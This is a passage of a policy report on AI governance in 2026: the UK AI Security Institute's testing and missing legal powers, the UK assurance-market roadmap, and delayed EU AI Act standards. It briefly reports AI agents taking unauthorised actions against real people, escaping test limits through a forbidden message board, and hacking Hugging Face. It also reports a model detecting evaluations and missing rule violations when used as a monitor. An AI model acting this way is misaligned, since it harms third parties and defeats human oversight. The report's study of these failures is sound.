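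Gomez and colleagues trace most of the failures to problems that arise before anyone applies a trigger. Even a well-drafted trigger is useless unless someone collects the relevant data and officials have agreed definitions for classifying it. For a threshold on AI research, the data would include the scores of unreleased models, the dates on which staff first used them, and the computing power and labour used to develop them. The definitions would include a fixed baseline and a rule for separating AI's contribution from that of extra computing power.

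Many existing laws would also react too late. Gomez and colleagues found that the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, mostly require companies to report an incident only after it has caused harm. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may detect the theft but never learn what the thieves did with the model. Public health rules avoid this problem by requiring countries to report any case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would likewise require a report whenever weights are stolen, a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, or a developer loses control over a model.

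One recommendation for harms that build up gradually is to borrow a method from financial regulation. Banks expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. A regulator could similarly monitor the speed of AI research and respond to an abnormal change, without having to decide exactly when research became "automated".

Verification need not take many people. METR's work at Anthropic took about half a year of one person's time, so repeating it every quarter at five companies would require only about ten full-time staff, if a government could find people with the necessary skills. Getting access would be harder. METR worked at Anthropic by invitation, and a company with something to hide could decline to invite anyone. A state would need a legal right to enter, interview staff and see internal results. It could keep commercial secrets confidential, as bank supervisors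 do, so a company's fear of helping competitors would not justify withholding evidence from the regulator.

To enforce a threshold, a state would also need the power to delay a release or halt a training run, officials who can use that power within weeks, and courts that can hear an appeal before the decision is out of date. Foreign developers would still be free to continue if only one country had such a law. Karnofsky expected commitments would eventually need regulation and probably international coordination. In 2024 he thought the first rules based on tested commitments might be possible in about two years.

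## How Britain built a state testing body, the AI Security Institute

A state that wants to enforce a capability threshold needs both staff who can test models and the legal power to make developers cooperate. Britain has spent three years building up the staff. The AI Security Institute, which measured GPT-5.5's hacking ability in April 2026, has more than a hundred technical staff, but it cannot demand access to a model or delay its release.

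### What ministers wanted the institute to be ready for

The institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. That November, ministers made it permanent and renamed it the AI Safety Institute. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), did not predict when any level of AI would arrive. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise", for Britain and the rest of the world, when AI suddenly improved.

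A government that trusts no particular forecast can adopt such a mission, because advances in AI could surprise it on any timeline. The department promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money. Work started immediately, which suited ministers who expected human-level AI soon, and the government could stop the funding if progress stalled, as ministers who expected it late might want.

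DSIT named four subjects for the early tests: abilities that criminals or weapon-makers could misuse, effects on society such as bias, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of human control. Officials wrote that, under loss of control, the institute might track whether AI could help create more powerful AI. Three years later, its letter to the prime minister was about this.

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and added a team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told Parliament that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud. His examples did not include bias or harm to democracy, which were in the founding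 document. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* criticised a new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a turn towards military uses of AI, which carry their own security risks.

The narrower focus also means the institute is preparing mainly for dangers that would matter most if AI improves quickly. If progress is slow, as in the mildest of the government's scenarios for 2030, most of the harm would come from ordinary products, which Britain leaves to existing regulators and private assurance firms.

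### Recruitment and pay

British civil servants normally get their jobs through fair and open competition, which is slow. The institute wanted to hire people who were used to starting a job about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission regulates civil service hiring, and the law lets it make exceptions to open competition for urgent or highly specialised work.

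In 2024 the institute asked for help, and the commission devised "Class Approvals". These let a department fill a certain type of job without open competition, on conditions the commission sets in advance. At the institute, candidates had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews, and managers had to report regularly on whom they had hired. The commission first allowed a small number of posts, raised the number once it was satisfied with the reports, and has since offered the scheme to other organisations.

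These appointments are temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) shows that the institute's head of testing started in April 2025 on a 24-month approval. The science department confirmed in *Appointments by exception since 4 July 2024* that many of its appointments by exception were technical staff for the institute, some of them short-term. The institute may therefore have to replace or reappoint experienced evaluators every two years, while the models they test become harder to assess.

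The institute cannot match industry pay. In June 2026 the government advertised for a director to run it jointly with its chief research officer, at £100,000 to £162,500 a year plus a generous pension. According to the advertisement, the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, the institute had about 200 staff, over 100 of them technical. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that it has attracted leading specialists despite the lower pay. The institute can offer them early access to the most advanced models, so losing that access would also make hiring harder.

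### How long the institute took to build

The institute's chair reported that it had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year (Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*). By May it had more than 30, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. It had grown by at least two people a month since February but needed about three a month to reach its target. Over the next two years, the technical staff grew by nearly three a month on average.

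| Date | Months since the announcement | Technical staff | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 0 | – | Government announces the taskforce |
| November 2023 | 7 | – | Taskforce becomes a permanent institute |
| February 2024 | 10 | 23 | Team is recruiting to keep up with new models |
| May 2024 | 13 | More than 30 | First published results, from tests of public models |
| November 2024 | 19 | – | 16 models evaluated in the institute's first year |
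| June 2026 | 38 | More than 100 | About 200 staff in all |
| November 2026 | 43 | More than 100 | Still no legal power to obtain a model |

Britain therefore took about a year to publish its first tests, a year and a half to start testing new models regularly, and three years to build a team of the present size. The legal powers have already taken longer than any of these, and it is unclear when they will arrive.

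Other governments should treat these figures as optimistic, because Britain started with £100 million, the support of a prime minister, priority use of a national supercomputer, promises of access from the leading companies, and London's AI researchers to recruit from. A newcomer would not have to build everything itself, though. The institute has released Inspect, its testing software, free of charge, and evaluators in other countries already use it.

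A government that announced a similar body today and matched Britain's pace would publish its first results in January 2028 and be testing new models regularly by that July. If Kokotajlo's August forecast of an automated coder in spring 2028 proved right, the new body would still be learning when it was most needed. If human-level AI arrived in 2050, it would have more than twenty years to improve its methods, and the main risk would be that a finance ministry closed it before then.

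### What happens in an evaluation before release

A pre-deployment evaluation begins when a developer agrees to let the institute use a model before its public release. The institute then combines several methods, which it described in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* (November 2024). Automated benchmarks with hundreds of questions give a quick picture of what the model knows. Specialists in weapons or hacking then work through realistic scenarios with the model and try to get dangerous help. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute said its testers had obtained instructions for chemical and biological weapons this way.

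The institute's slowest method is the human uplift study, the kind of volunteer trial that Karnofsky described. The participants are people such as novices or computing students.

The institute also tests what models can do on their own. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes autonomy tasks that include simplified AI research, simplified attempts by a model to copy itself to other computers, and tests of the skills it would need before it could copy itself. To find the limits of a model's ability, evaluators often switch off some of its safety filters and give it internet access, which is itself risky. In July 2026, agents in 10 of 122 runs of one cybersecurity exercise took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed this a week later in its *Incident Report*.

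After testing, the developer and the government receive the findings, but the public sees only some of them, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon would be dangerous. Developers have fixed problems that the institute found. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before release.

The institute does not certify models as safe, and companies decide whether to release them. From the start, officials warned that evaluations might miss the full extent of a model's abilities and could not guarantee that its safeguards would work. A company can ignore the findings, hand over an early version that differs from the one it sells, or decline to take part. It can also use a model internally for months without offering it for testing. If AI is speeding up AI research, the institute would most want to test models during those months.

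### Whether access should be voluntary

The voluntary arrangement got the institute started quickly because ministers did not have to define a frontier model in law. By the end of its first year, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had let it test their most advanced models. Companies also gain from taking part. Some tests for national security threats draw on secret knowledge, so only a government can run them, and the institute can warn developers about dangers that their staff are not cleared to know about. Engineers may also speak more openly to researchers who cannot fine their employer.

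In November 2024 the institute welcomed the government's plan to put it on a statutory footing, calling this "a critical step" towards the power and independence it needed. By the following summer, ministers were no longer speaking of the plan. When the minister Feryal Clark was asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, she replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The same source shows that Baroness Lloyd gave a similar answer in October to a question about binding regulatory functions.

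Regulating AI where it is used makes sense for a tool that reads X-rays, because the health regulator knows what a hospital needs. It does not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research, since no hospital or bank is using it. That gap matters more now than it did in 2025, when AI did little of the research at AI companies.

In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The institute's work depends on access to these models. Access returned after 17 days, but the episode showed that a foreign government could interrupt it even when no company was in dispute with the institute.

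A British law might not have prevented this. It could have required companies to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain, but a company with contrary instructions from the American government would then have had to disobey one government or the other. The simplest way out would have been to delay the British release, which would have left British users without the model and the institute still unable to test it. Legal powers would help more when a company itself is reluctant to submit a model than when the American government objects.

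Legal powers would still be worth having, because a company now faces no penalty for refusing to cooperate. The institute also has to stay on good terms with the firms it examines, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism, though nobody has shown that it does. Parliament could begin with a limited duty, such as requiring any large developer operating in Britain to tell the institute what its most capable internal model can do and to answer questions about it. This would be easier to enforce against Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, than against a company whose models and staff are in California.

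Cavanaugh and Camilleri agree that privileged access is no longer certain and that changing this would require legislation, but they want the institute to rely less on testing before release. They suggest it could help private testing firms become trustworthy suppliers and research neglected subjects, such as how to trace the actions of AI agents. They see its independence from both AI superpowers as an advantage in that work. These changes would keep the institute useful if access ended, but they would not give ministers a way to find out what an unreleased model can do.

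### The measures of October 2026

By autumn, Parliament was also asking whether voluntary commitments were enough. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test by communicating through a message board they were not supposed to use, and had hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the government what developers had to report after such an incident and whether it was considering new legal requirements. Her letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), also raised a possible conflict of interest because Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, planned to keep chairing a public research agency while working for Anthropic.

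The government announced a set of measures on 12 October, the day after newspapers reported that the institute's access had returned. The most advanced measure, which had little to do with frontier developers, was to extend the work of two pilot projects. Officials had used frontier AI in these projects to find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses in government computer systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

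The plans for AI incidents were less developed. The Cabinet Office said it would look at how to identify and report near misses, and would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to an incident involving AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The government also promised to support AI verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested a system, and said details would follow in the coming months.

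Compulsory near-miss reporting that covered developers would answer one of Onwurah's questions. A law on hospitals and power companies might instead require the organisation that suffers the attack to report it. In the July case, that would have been Hugging Face, not the company whose agents escaped.

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) defended the emphasis on capacity by comparing it to factory inspection in the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little until 1833, when the state appointed inspectors, at first only four for thousands of mills. Narayan argued that new institutions with expertise mattered as much as new laws. This is a good argument for having founded the institute before writing the rules, but the Act of 1833 also gave inspectors the right to enter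 mills, and the institute's hundred specialists have no equivalent right.

### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. The government published the four-page letter the next day. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) described how AI companies were using their models to build the next ones. The directors warned that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

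A German blog post, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), summarises the evidence behind the warning. For each day of their own work, each OpenAI researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic reports that AI leads 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures come from the companies and measure the amount of work AI does, not its quality. The directors also cited METR's assessment of Anthropic, so their letter isn't wholly independent of the evidence that led Anthropic to declare its threshold met.

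Some of the evidence on human control comes from the institute's own tests. According to ai-monitor, GPT-6.2 Astra detected that it was being tested in 85% of runs, although the evaluators had tried to disguise the tests. When used to monitor another model, it missed 19% of known rule violations. It missed 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning, which should have made the job easier. Few people check such monitors. At Anthropic, where about 30,000 agents work at once, staff read roughly one in every 2,000 of the records that the automatic system flags.

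The directors believed that on the current course AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but wrote that they "remain highly uncertain". The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, likewise says that progress could slow down as well as speed up. The directors were more definite about safety, writing that current techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

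### Acting on an uncertain warning

Burnham read the qualification aloud to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and acted anyway. The definite part of the letter gave him a reason to act regardless of the forecast. If nobody can show that safety techniques will work on much stronger systems, a government has grounds to prepare even if those systems are ten years away.

Most of what he announced was also cheap or useful on any timeline. A committee of ministers costs almost nothing, and better defences for hospitals will stop ordinary criminals as well as AI agents. None of the measures slows AI development or bans anything. They are close to what RAND calls no-regret. Even the whole £500 million in the Budget would be justified if it cut the chance of a £100 billion loss by half a percentage point, which a minister can believe while being highly uncertain about timelines.

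A recent attack also influenced the response. The week before, hackers had forced Department for Work and Pensions services offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted them. He told the committee that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. This helps explain why so much of the response concerns cyber defence, even though the letter was mainly about AI research. Attacks on government computers are already happening, so officials can plan for them without a forecast.

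The government's own account conveyed somewhat less uncertainty. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, quotes Burnham as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point", but leaves out the directors' doubts. He added before the committee that it was "not all doom". If progress slows in 2027, people will remember the tipping point better than the caveat, and may find the institute's next warning harder to believe.

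### What Britain has funded and what it has promised

The new Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, needs no legislation, so he can set it up quickly. The £500 million was in the Budget before the directors sent their letter. The Prime Minister's Office says it is for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It adds to £200 million from the last Spending Review. The government has not said how much of the new money the institute will get.

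The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten the rules for essential services such as energy and water, extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and require firms to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill does not cover government departments, despite the attack on one of them. Ministers will propose an amendment that commits them only to reviewing whether public services should be covered.

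| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Institute's tests of the latest models | Under way, with the companies' consent |
| £500 million for testing, cyber defence and public services | In the Budget, with no published division |
| AI Cabinet committee | Announced on 30 November |
| Wider use of frontier AI in government cyber defence | Two pilots done, extension announced |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not yet law |
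| Plan for incidents involving AI agents | Officials are working on it |
| Reporting of near misses | Under consideration |
| Support for AI verification | Promised, without details |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Due on 9 December |
| Manchester Compact | Proposal for the G20 |

Burnham wants the Manchester Compact to be the main result of Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. It has four parts. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is used for good and kept from people who would misuse it. The institute will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

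The institute will also have to evaluate new models, prepare for agent incidents and help other countries, since Burnham has offered them its expertise. Cavanaugh and Camilleri had warned two weeks earlier that overstretching its technical staff was the main thing to avoid. At its hiring rate so far, the institute would add only about 35 technical specialists in the next year, even with more money.

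ai-monitor objects that rules which begin when a product goes on sale come too late, and that voluntary commitments are a blunt weapon against companies that improve their models in private. The compact's demand for independent checks could meet this objection, depending on what the G20 agrees, but Britain's own law does not yet give anyone the right to carry them out. The leaders' summit is in November 2027. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long, and on the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, a company will probably prefer AI researchers to the best human ones at some point that year.

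## Britain's plan for a private AI assurance market

The Manchester Compact proposes that independent experts check AI developers, but somebody has to train those experts. The AI Security Institute concentrates on security risks from the most advanced models. For most other AI, the British government is counting on private firms. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which DSIT published in September 2025, sets out the government's plan for them.

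The roadmap says transformative AI is increasingly likely "in the near future". It describes such AI as performing at or above human level on most cognitive tasks, which is close to what forecasters call human-level AI. It gives no year or probability and cites no forecast. The roadmap uses this prospect to justify an £11 million innovation fund, but little else in the plan depends on it. The market projection runs to 2035, and the steps towards a new profession have no end date.

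### The market and its projected growth

DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in Britain, employed about 12,600 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy. The consultancy Frontier Economics did the economic analysis for the report.

Only 84 of those firms specialise in AI assurance, and they account for £0.36 billion of the total. The largest group is 225 AI developers, which know far more than outsiders about how models are made. Another 182 are diversified firms, and 33 are companies that have adopted AI and do assurance in-house. Much of the market is therefore not independent of the companies that build AI. People in DSIT's focus groups said they would not trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit motive.

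The roadmap says the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed. It does not explain how anyone calculated this. The method behind an earlier and much lower figure is simple. In Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*, the consultants assumed that growth would continue at about the rate of the previous five years, and arrived at £6.53 billion even if many of the market's problems persist. The yearly growth that each figure requires is

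growth = (value in 2035 / value in 2024)^(1/11) − 1

which gives 18.5% for the lower projection and 30.5% for the higher one. The £12 billion between them is presumably the reward for removing the barriers, and it is the part that the roadmap leaves unexplained.

Under the higher projection, AI assurance in 2035 would be about 1.6 times as large as Britain's whole AI sector was in 2024, when that sector added £11.8 billion to the economy, according to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*. This is possible, since the sector had doubled in a year. People close to the plan use both projections. When the government launched its assurance consortium in June 2026, the announcement cited £18.8 billion, but a director of the trade association techUK said in the same announcement that the market could grow sixfold, which matches the lower projection.

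Neither number is much use for planning around human-level AI. Extending a five-year trend to 2035 assumes that nothing abrupt happens before then, which is hard to reconcile with human-level AI arriving soon.

### Four obstacles

The roadmap lists quality, skills, access to information and innovation as the obstacles to growing the market. Customers cannot easily tell good assurance from bad. Assurance practitioners can earn certificates, but none comes from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. A World Privacy Forum review that DSIT cites found that about 38% of the AI governance tools it examined mentioned, recommended or used metrics that could lead to harm, so an honest firm could follow its tool's instructions and still give bad advice.

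Skills are scarce because an auditor may need to understand machine learning, law, governance and the customer's industry. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance firms train their own auditors, because relevant courses are expensive and often have little practical use.

An auditor's access can range from reading a company's documents to "white box" access, which means examining a model's inner workings. Companies hesitate to share training data they regard as a commercial secret, and some have never recorded the information an auditor would ask for. The roadmap suggests guidelines, transparency standards and secure computing environments in which an auditor can test a model without taking a copy. The AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined have piloted such an environment.

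In the roadmap, "innovation" means developing new ways to test new AI abilities. Investors have little incentive to fund this research, and Britain has few places where developers and assurers can do it together.

These obstacles reinforce each other. A firm without access to models cannot develop good tests, and a training provider does not know what to teach until good tests exist.

### Three ways to ensure quality

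Suppose a hospital wants an independent auditor to check whether software that reads X-rays works equally well for men and women. The government considered three ways to assure the hospital that the audit will be competent.

The first is to assess the auditor. Under professional certification, auditors would take a course and prove that they had learned the material. Under professional registration, an authority would judge their existing skills and experience against a professional standard, as with dentists and lawyers. Either scheme needs an agreed list of skills, a code of conduct and available training. The government gave a consortium a year to prepare the skills list and the code of conduct, but set no date for the scheme itself.

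The second option is to certify the process she uses, in this case the bias test. This requires a technical standard for the test and an inspector to confirm that her firm follows it. Standards exist for bias, performance testing and risk assessment, but many are new and few firms use them. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. The auditor's firm might also need a new certificate every time the test improved.

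The third is to accredit her firm, which means UKAS would check that it is competent, impartial and consistent. But UKAS needs a standard to check against, and assurance firms do such different work that one set of requirements would hardly fit them all.

The government chose to begin with people because it thought the market too immature for the other two. Certifying a process could imply that experts agree on a method when they do not. An auditor's knowledge of statistics, law and professional ethics remains useful when the method changes. Even so, the government said it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body immediately. It suggested starting with auditing, which is more mature than other kinds of AI assurance.

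In ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), the accountancy institute's head of technology policy noted that firms can already apply ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, to AI, although people disagree about whether it is sufficient. The standard covers how to plan an engagement and report on it, which is some help to the hospital, but the auditor still needs a sound test for bias.

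### What existed a year later

The consortium took nine months to convene. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* announced it in June 2026 and gave its initial term as one year. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, leads the group, and Emma McGuigan chairs it. Its members include UKAS, the standards body BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and the Ada Lovelace Institute. BCS campaigns for the government to require AI practitioners to register with a professional body, ideally at chartered level, so it has an interest in what the consortium recommends.

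BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium should produce in its first year: a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, a statement of the information assurers need, and recommendations on data standards and the profession's future. In September 2026, techUK's *One year on* described work on the code, the framework and the information requirements as under way. The sector still had no agreed skills framework or professional body.

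The innovation fund's progress is harder to trace. The roadmap scheduled a first round of applications for spring 2026, and so did DSIT's January progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). In July, the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) still described the grants in the future tense, and in September techUK was planning to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

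Most of the innovation fund's £11 million may already be committed. In January 2026 the government signed a four-year contract with NPL, Britain's national measurement institute, to run a Centre for AI Measurement. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) values the contract at £10.5 million before tax, and Crick's *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (2026) describes the centre as part of the fund. If all the contract money comes from the fund, about £500,000 remains for everyone else. But DSIT's January report lists the fund and the centre separately. NPL has also mentioned future funding opportunities through the centre, so some of the contract money might reach other firms as grants.

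The centre is supposed to improve how evaluators define what they are measuring and how they calculate the uncertainty in a result. Its contract sets low minimum targets, including three research outputs and three events a year. The centre took evidence on which testing problems to tackle first until 9 October 2026. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists the opening event for 10 November, 14 months after the roadmap.

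The most complete part is accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. UKAS checks certification bodies, which check companies' management systems, and the companies manage their own AI. In September 2025 UKAS had seven certification bodies near the end of the process and 12 more at earlier stages. According to the measurement trade association BMTA, UKAS granted the first accreditation to BSI in January 2026. UKAS had been developing the scheme since at least July 2024, so the first accreditation took at least a year and a half, even though the standard was already finished. This work began before the roadmap, so it is weak evidence that the roadmap is succeeding.

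| Part of the plan | Delivered | Still planned |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | Launched in June 2026 | Recommendations, due by about June 2027 |
| Code of ethics, skills framework and information requirements | Work under way in September 2026 | Finished versions, due by about June 2027 |
| Professional certification or registration | Nothing yet | A scheme, with no date |
| Innovation fund | £11 million announced | Open grants, first promised for spring 2026 |
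| Centre for AI Measurement | Contract running since April 2026 | Research until March 2030 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation | First certification body accredited in January 2026 | Accreditation of further bodies |

### If human-level AI arrives early or late

If the consortium finishes in June 2027 and a certification scheme then takes 18 months, as UKAS's did, the first certified auditors would start work around the end of 2028, months after Kokotajlo expects an automated coder. If the market follows Frontier Economics' trend, it would be worth about £2 billion in 2028, twice its size in 2024, but most of its staff would have no recognised qualification.

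The early arrival of human-level AI could also change the auditor's job. AI that matches people at most cognitive work could do much of the testing and paperwork, which would relieve the staff shortage, but someone would still have to check the AI's work. A skills framework written in 2027 could be out of date before its first students graduated. The consortium has asked its members to consider what an AI assurance professional will be doing in five years, by which time the early forecasts expect human-level AI to exist.

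If human-level AI arrives in 2050, the plan looks much better. Britain would have had two decades to correct its standards, train auditors and learn which certificates predict good results. Meanwhile, the auditors would have justified their cost by checking ordinary software. The main risk would be that auditors with an established exam and a lucrative certificate may be reluctant to admit that their methods no longer work.

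The plan would cost the public so little that it counts as a no-regret measure in RAND's sense. But it may not be enough, and if human-level AI arrives early, most of the plan would take effect too late to help.

### What carries over to frontier models

The government intended some of this work for very capable systems. The centre's contract calls for research "with a focus on highly capable AI systems", and the fund has a similar aim. Better ways of expressing uncertainty would help anyone who tests a frontier model or measures how fast a company is progressing, as METR does at Anthropic.

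The code of ethics and the information requirements could also carry over. METR's assessment was third-party assurance of a frontier developer, and it raised questions the profession would need to settle, such as whether an assurer may accept free use of the client's products and what it should do when the client removes most of the informative evidence. A voluntary British code would not bind either party, but outsiders could use it to judge the conduct of both.

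An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is much less useful here. It can show that a laboratory has assigned responsibilities and follows a process for assessing risk, but not whether its newest model can help someone build a weapon. The hospital has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the certificate would not show whether the software reads X-rays accurately. The roadmap does not cover certification of AI products.

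Most customers want assurance for ordinary uses. In DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders, 98% were familiar with risk assessments and 94% with compliance audits, but only 35% knew of red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Assurance firms will tend to hire staff for the services customers already understand. Few of those customers could pay for frontier testing or get an auditor access to the laboratory that built the model.

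The government's spending follows the same division. The AI Security Institute received £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, about 22 times the innovation fund. HM Treasury added £120 million in October (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

### Whether to let the market mature

The best evidence for waiting to require certification is that the market has grown without it. A government study in 2023 found 17 specialised AI assurance companies, and the 2024 study found 84, though some of the increase may come from more thorough counting. Investors, insurers and procurement teams have begun to ask for evidence about AI, according to techUK. Cybersecurity is an encouraging precedent, with an assurance industry worth nearly £4 billion to the British economy. Many AI assurance tools use doubtful metrics, and early certification might give the worst of them an official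 mark. It would also favour large firms that can spend a year on paperwork over the small specialists that the government wants to encourage.

The first argument against patience is that the plan has already been slow. In November 2024 DSIT promised the roadmap by the end of the year, but published it in September 2025. The consortium launched 19 months after the market study, and frontier models kept improving in that time.

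The market also has problems that time alone may not fix. Frontier Economics found that buyers cannot judge what they are buying, that some of the benefit of assurance goes to people who do not pay for it, and that uncertainty about AI and poor coordination hold the market back. A company that pays for a thorough test protects its customers and neighbours as well as itself, so it will tend to buy less testing than society needs. DSIT estimated that potential demand exceeded the market's turnover by between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion, a wide range that mostly reflects how little is known about what customers would buy.

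The experience of Britain's security services is the strongest evidence that organisations with urgent needs should not wait for outside assurance. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 interviews with officials and industry providers. National security organisations adopted AI when outside assurance was only beginning to develop, so they built their own teams, and they still do most of the work in-house. The armed forces lack the staff to do the same, and several interviewees called outside firms "critical" to them. Yet secrecy and slow procurement make outside help hard to obtain, and police forces tend to return to the same few vetted companies. The study is small, but it suggests that a market helps organisations that lack their own experts, and that those with experts can move faster alone.

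Waiting for the assurance market to develop is therefore reasonable for recruitment software and X-ray readers, because the need for auditors grows with adoption and mistakes are usually limited to one product. It is a poor plan for frontier models because, even with the roadmap's voluntary measures, developers can decline to hire an auditor and the worst risks fall on people who are not their customers.

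Ministers could use government purchasing to make the ordinary market grow faster. In 2024 DSIT was considering whether to build a self-assessment tool, AI Management Essentials, into government procurement. Self-assessment creates no work for independent auditors, but a department buying AI could instead require an outside test and write the auditor's access to information into the contract. This would not require a new law or a fully established auditing profession. It would work well with a small supplier that needs the sale, but less well with a frontier laboratory that doesn't.

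## The EU AI Act's fixed dates and late standards

Britain is waiting for its assurance market to grow before requiring anyone to use it, whereas the European Union began with the requirement. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, set fixed dates for companies' legal duties, but the standards bodies, national governments and certification firms it relied on were not ready in time. On 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties for "high-risk" AI were due to start, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect and postponed them.

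Legislators set the Act's dates by counting from its entry into force, not by forecasting AI progress. Bans on certain practices apply after six months, rules for general-purpose models after a year, rules for most high-risk systems after two years, and rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products after three. Companies can budget for a fixed date, and officials never have to decide whether a condition has been met before a rule applies. But a duty can fall due before anyone can perform or check it.

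### From a request for standards to a certificate

The high-risk rules cover certain uses of AI in areas such as recruitment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. They also cover products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside check under European product law and either are AI systems or contain AI as a safety component. Sorting job applications is a high-risk use, and software that reads X-rays is normally a high-risk product.

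The Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate and robust, among other things, but does not specify the tests. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply them. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators must assume its system meets the matching legal requirements unless they can show otherwise. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that British certifiers use, does not give a company this presumption.

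The European Commission, the EU's executive, first requested the standards in May 2023, while the Act was still a bill. It replaced the request in 2025, and CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes the standards meant to fulfil it. Working groups in JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, draft each standard and put it out for comment, a stage called the enquiry. National members then hold a formal vote. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that after publication, the Commission checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption applies only once the standard is listed there.

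The standards were due by August 2025, a year before companies would need them, but the newsletter adamleonsmith reported that CEN and CENELEC now expected to adopt them in 2026. In October 2025 the two bodies explained a shortcut in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A draft that passes the enquiry skips the formal vote, and the committee deals with any comments in the next version, which it starts preparing as soon as the first is published.

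The shortcut means publishing standards before fixing their known faults. This seems reasonable, since AI changes so fast that the committee would have to revise the standards early anyway. But it also removes a check from a process already under criticism. A complainant to the European Ombudsman had questioned the transparency of the drafting and the diversity of the committee's experts.

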